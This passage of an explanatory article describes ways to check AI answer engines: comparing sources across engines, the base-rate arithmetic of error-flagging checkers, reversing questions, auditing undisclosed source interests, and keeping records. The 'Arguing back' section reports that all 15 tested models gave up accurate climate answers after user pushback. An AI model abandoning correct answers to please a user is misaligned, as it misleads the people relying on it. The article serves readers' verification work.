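A second answer engine is a better check if it makes different mistakes from the first, which depends partly on which sources each one uses. Huang and colleagues listed the 100 web domains each system cited most, then measured the overlap between pairs of lists by dividing the number of domains they shared by the number of distinct domains across both. This overlap was 24% for AI Overviews and GPT-4o mini with search, and 68% for AI Overviews and ordinary Google results.

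Those percentages understate how much the lists overlap. A score of 24% means that about 39 of each system's 100 domains were also on the other's list, and 68% means about 81 were. Still, moving from an AI Overview to a chatbot with different search sources changes the evidence more than scrolling down the same Google page does. But Wikipedia was the most cited domain in every system, so one bad edit there could still mislead several engines at once.

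As with repeated requests, disagreement is more informative than agreement. It's also common, even within one company's products. Huang and colleagues cite an audit in which Hu and others (2026) compared AI Overviews with featured snippets, the web page passages that Google displays above its results. The two disagreed on 33% of queries about baby care and pregnancy. A parent who notices such a conflict knows that the question needs a better source, but still doesn't know which answer to believe.

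Asking a chatbot to judge a claim is less reliable than asking it to find evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which models had to assign claims to categories of truthfulness. Without outside evidence, they scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight. Reasoning added only about 0.06, while high-quality, curated evidence helped much more. (A score of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of the verdicts were right, because rare categories count as much as common ones.)

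This fits the results from NPR and Full Fact, where chatbots often did well once a rebuttal existed. It also suggests that a reader is likely to get a more useful reply by giving the second chatbot the inspectors' report and asking what the inspectors wrote about the piers than by asking whether the first chatbot was right.

### What a warning is worth

Even a good checker produces many false alarms when most answers are right. Oumi marked 9% of AI Overviews wrong on its questions. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong answers and also flags 10% of correct ones by mistake. Out of 1,000 answers, the results would be:

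| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Correct answers | 91 | 819 | 910 |
| Total | 172 | 828 | 1,000 |

Only 81 of the 172 flags (47%) point to a real error. The checker is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, but there are ten times as many correct answers for it to flag by mistake.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common errors are. If 30% of answers were wrong, 79% of the flags would be right, but if 1% of answers were wrong, only 8% of the flags would be right. A tool that works well on deliberately difficult questions could therefore annoy people with false warnings in everyday use, without becoming any less accurate.

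A flag is still useful even though only 47% of flagged answers are wrong. It raises the chance of an error from 9% to 47%, which is a good reason to open a source but not to reject the answer. The absence of a flag may be more useful, since only nine of the 828 answers that passed are wrong, which cuts the risk from 9% to about 1.1%.

If a second checker had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the two would agree in flagging about 73 wrong answers and nine correct ones. These double flags would be right 89% of the time, compared with 47% for flags from one checker. If both checkers consult the same page, or learned the same mistake in training, their errors will coincide and the figure will fall between 47% and 89%. A second checker that uses different sources is therefore preferable to one that differs only in name.

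### Arguing back

Many people test an answer by telling the chatbot that it's wrong, which is a very unreliable check because the chatbot may abandon a correct answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports that in research backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models began with accurate answers about climate and gave them up after users pushed back.

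Models that "eventually" gave in may have differed in how long they held out. But even if a model gives in only some of the time, its doing so is weak evidence that its first answer was wrong. Suppose an engine abandons 60% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones when challenged. If 9% of its answers are wrong, then out of 1,000 answers it would abandon 54 wrong ones and 364 right ones. Only 13% of the abandoned answers would have been wrong.

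A neutral request such as "Which page gives that date?" is less likely to sway the engine's answer and gives the reader something to check. A reader who has contrary evidence will learn more by comparing the two sources directly than by seeing whether the engine changes its answer.

### Reversing the question

Reversing a question checks whether an engine is following the user's wording. For a factual question, the reader can ask whether the Pellerby footbridge is longer than 80 metres and, in a new conversation, whether it is shorter than 80 metres. If the engine answers yes both times, the reader knows that at least one answer is wrong without looking up the length. Two compatible answers prove much less, because the engine can be consistently wrong about the length.

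For a matter of opinion, the reader can ask for the case on each side, as auditors do with paired political prompts. This is a good way to recover arguments that the first answer omitted. For example, a reader who asks why the bridge should stay closed might learn about the residents' request. But asking for both sides is a poor test of bias, since one pair of answers has the same weakness as one quotation from the shopkeepers.

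Rewording a question can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to viewpoint. Huang and colleagues cite work by Jang and others (2026) on systems that decide when to retrieve pages. Rephrasing a question without changing its meaning altered those decisions and the quality of the answers. If two reversed questions produce answers of unequal quality, the engine may have searched for only one of them. Repeating each version a few times and comparing the links would help distinguish a slant from a chance difference in searching.

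### Relationships that an answer leaves out

None of these checks is designed to find a source's undisclosed interest. An answer might recommend a vacuum cleaner and cite a review that praises it, without mentioning that the manufacturer pays the reviewer a commission. The citation supports the claim, but the reader mistakes a paid recommendation for an independent one.

In September 2026, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, proposed a way to audit this in a single answer. For each source, an auditor makes four judgments:

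- *I*: the source has a relationship that bears on the question.
- *A*: the answer adopts the source's claim.
- *M*: the relationship affects how a reader should interpret the claim.
- *D*: the answer adequately discloses the relationship.

Each judgment is 1 for yes, 0 for no or U for unresolved. If all four have a value of 1 or 0, the result is:

Omission = *I* × *A* × *M* × (1 − *D*)

Suppose the owner of the Pellerby Gazette also runs an engineering firm that has bid to repair the bridge. The answer states the Gazette's figure of nine rusty piers as fact and doesn't mention the bid. The result is 1 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, which counts as an omission. If the answer had disclosed the bid, *D* would be 1 and the result would be 0. The number of piers would be wrong in both cases, but truth and support are checked separately from this audit.

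If the auditor can't find out who owns the newspaper, *I* is unresolved and so is the whole result. This rule is the most useful part of the proposal because it prevents auditors from treating a failure to find a connection as proof of independence, which is an easy mistake to make.

The rule is also strict. Four judgments with three possible values give 81 combinations, of which one is an omission, 15 are not, and 65 stay unresolved. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a looser rule is legitimate. Under that rule, for example, an answer that clearly discloses the relationship has no omission, however the auditor makes the other three judgments. The looser rule would resolve 66 combinations instead of 16. It makes more sense for someone checking one answer, while the strict rule suits an archive that other auditors will need to review.

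So far, the researchers have tested their software only on synthetic records with the judgments already filled in. It gave the intended result for all 81 combinations and rejected 192 records that they had deliberately damaged. Nobody has yet tested whether people agree on the four judgments for real web pages, or whether software could make them, so the proposal can't show how often answer engines leave out such relationships.

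Getting people to agree on *M* may be the hardest part. Most people would want to know about a commission on a vacuum cleaner, but they might disagree about whether it matters that a newspaper once ran advertisements for the engineering firm. Zhou and colleagues want at least two trained people to label each case independently before anyone uses the method to measure real answers, which seems like the minimum.

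### Keeping a record

The proposal also requires saved copies of the answer and its sources, because an auditor may not get the same answer again. The model, the search results or the cited pages may have changed, and many systems choose words partly at random.

Failing to reproduce an error is weak evidence that it never occurred. If an engine gives a wrong deadline one time in ten, an auditor who asks ten times still has a 35% chance of never seeing the error.

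A screenshot preserves an answer's wording but usually not its evidence. Someone who may need to prove an error later should also keep the exact question, the date and time, the name of the product and model, and copies of the linked pages. Zhou and colleagues give each saved file a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The code can't prove, however, that the answer was genuine when it was saved.
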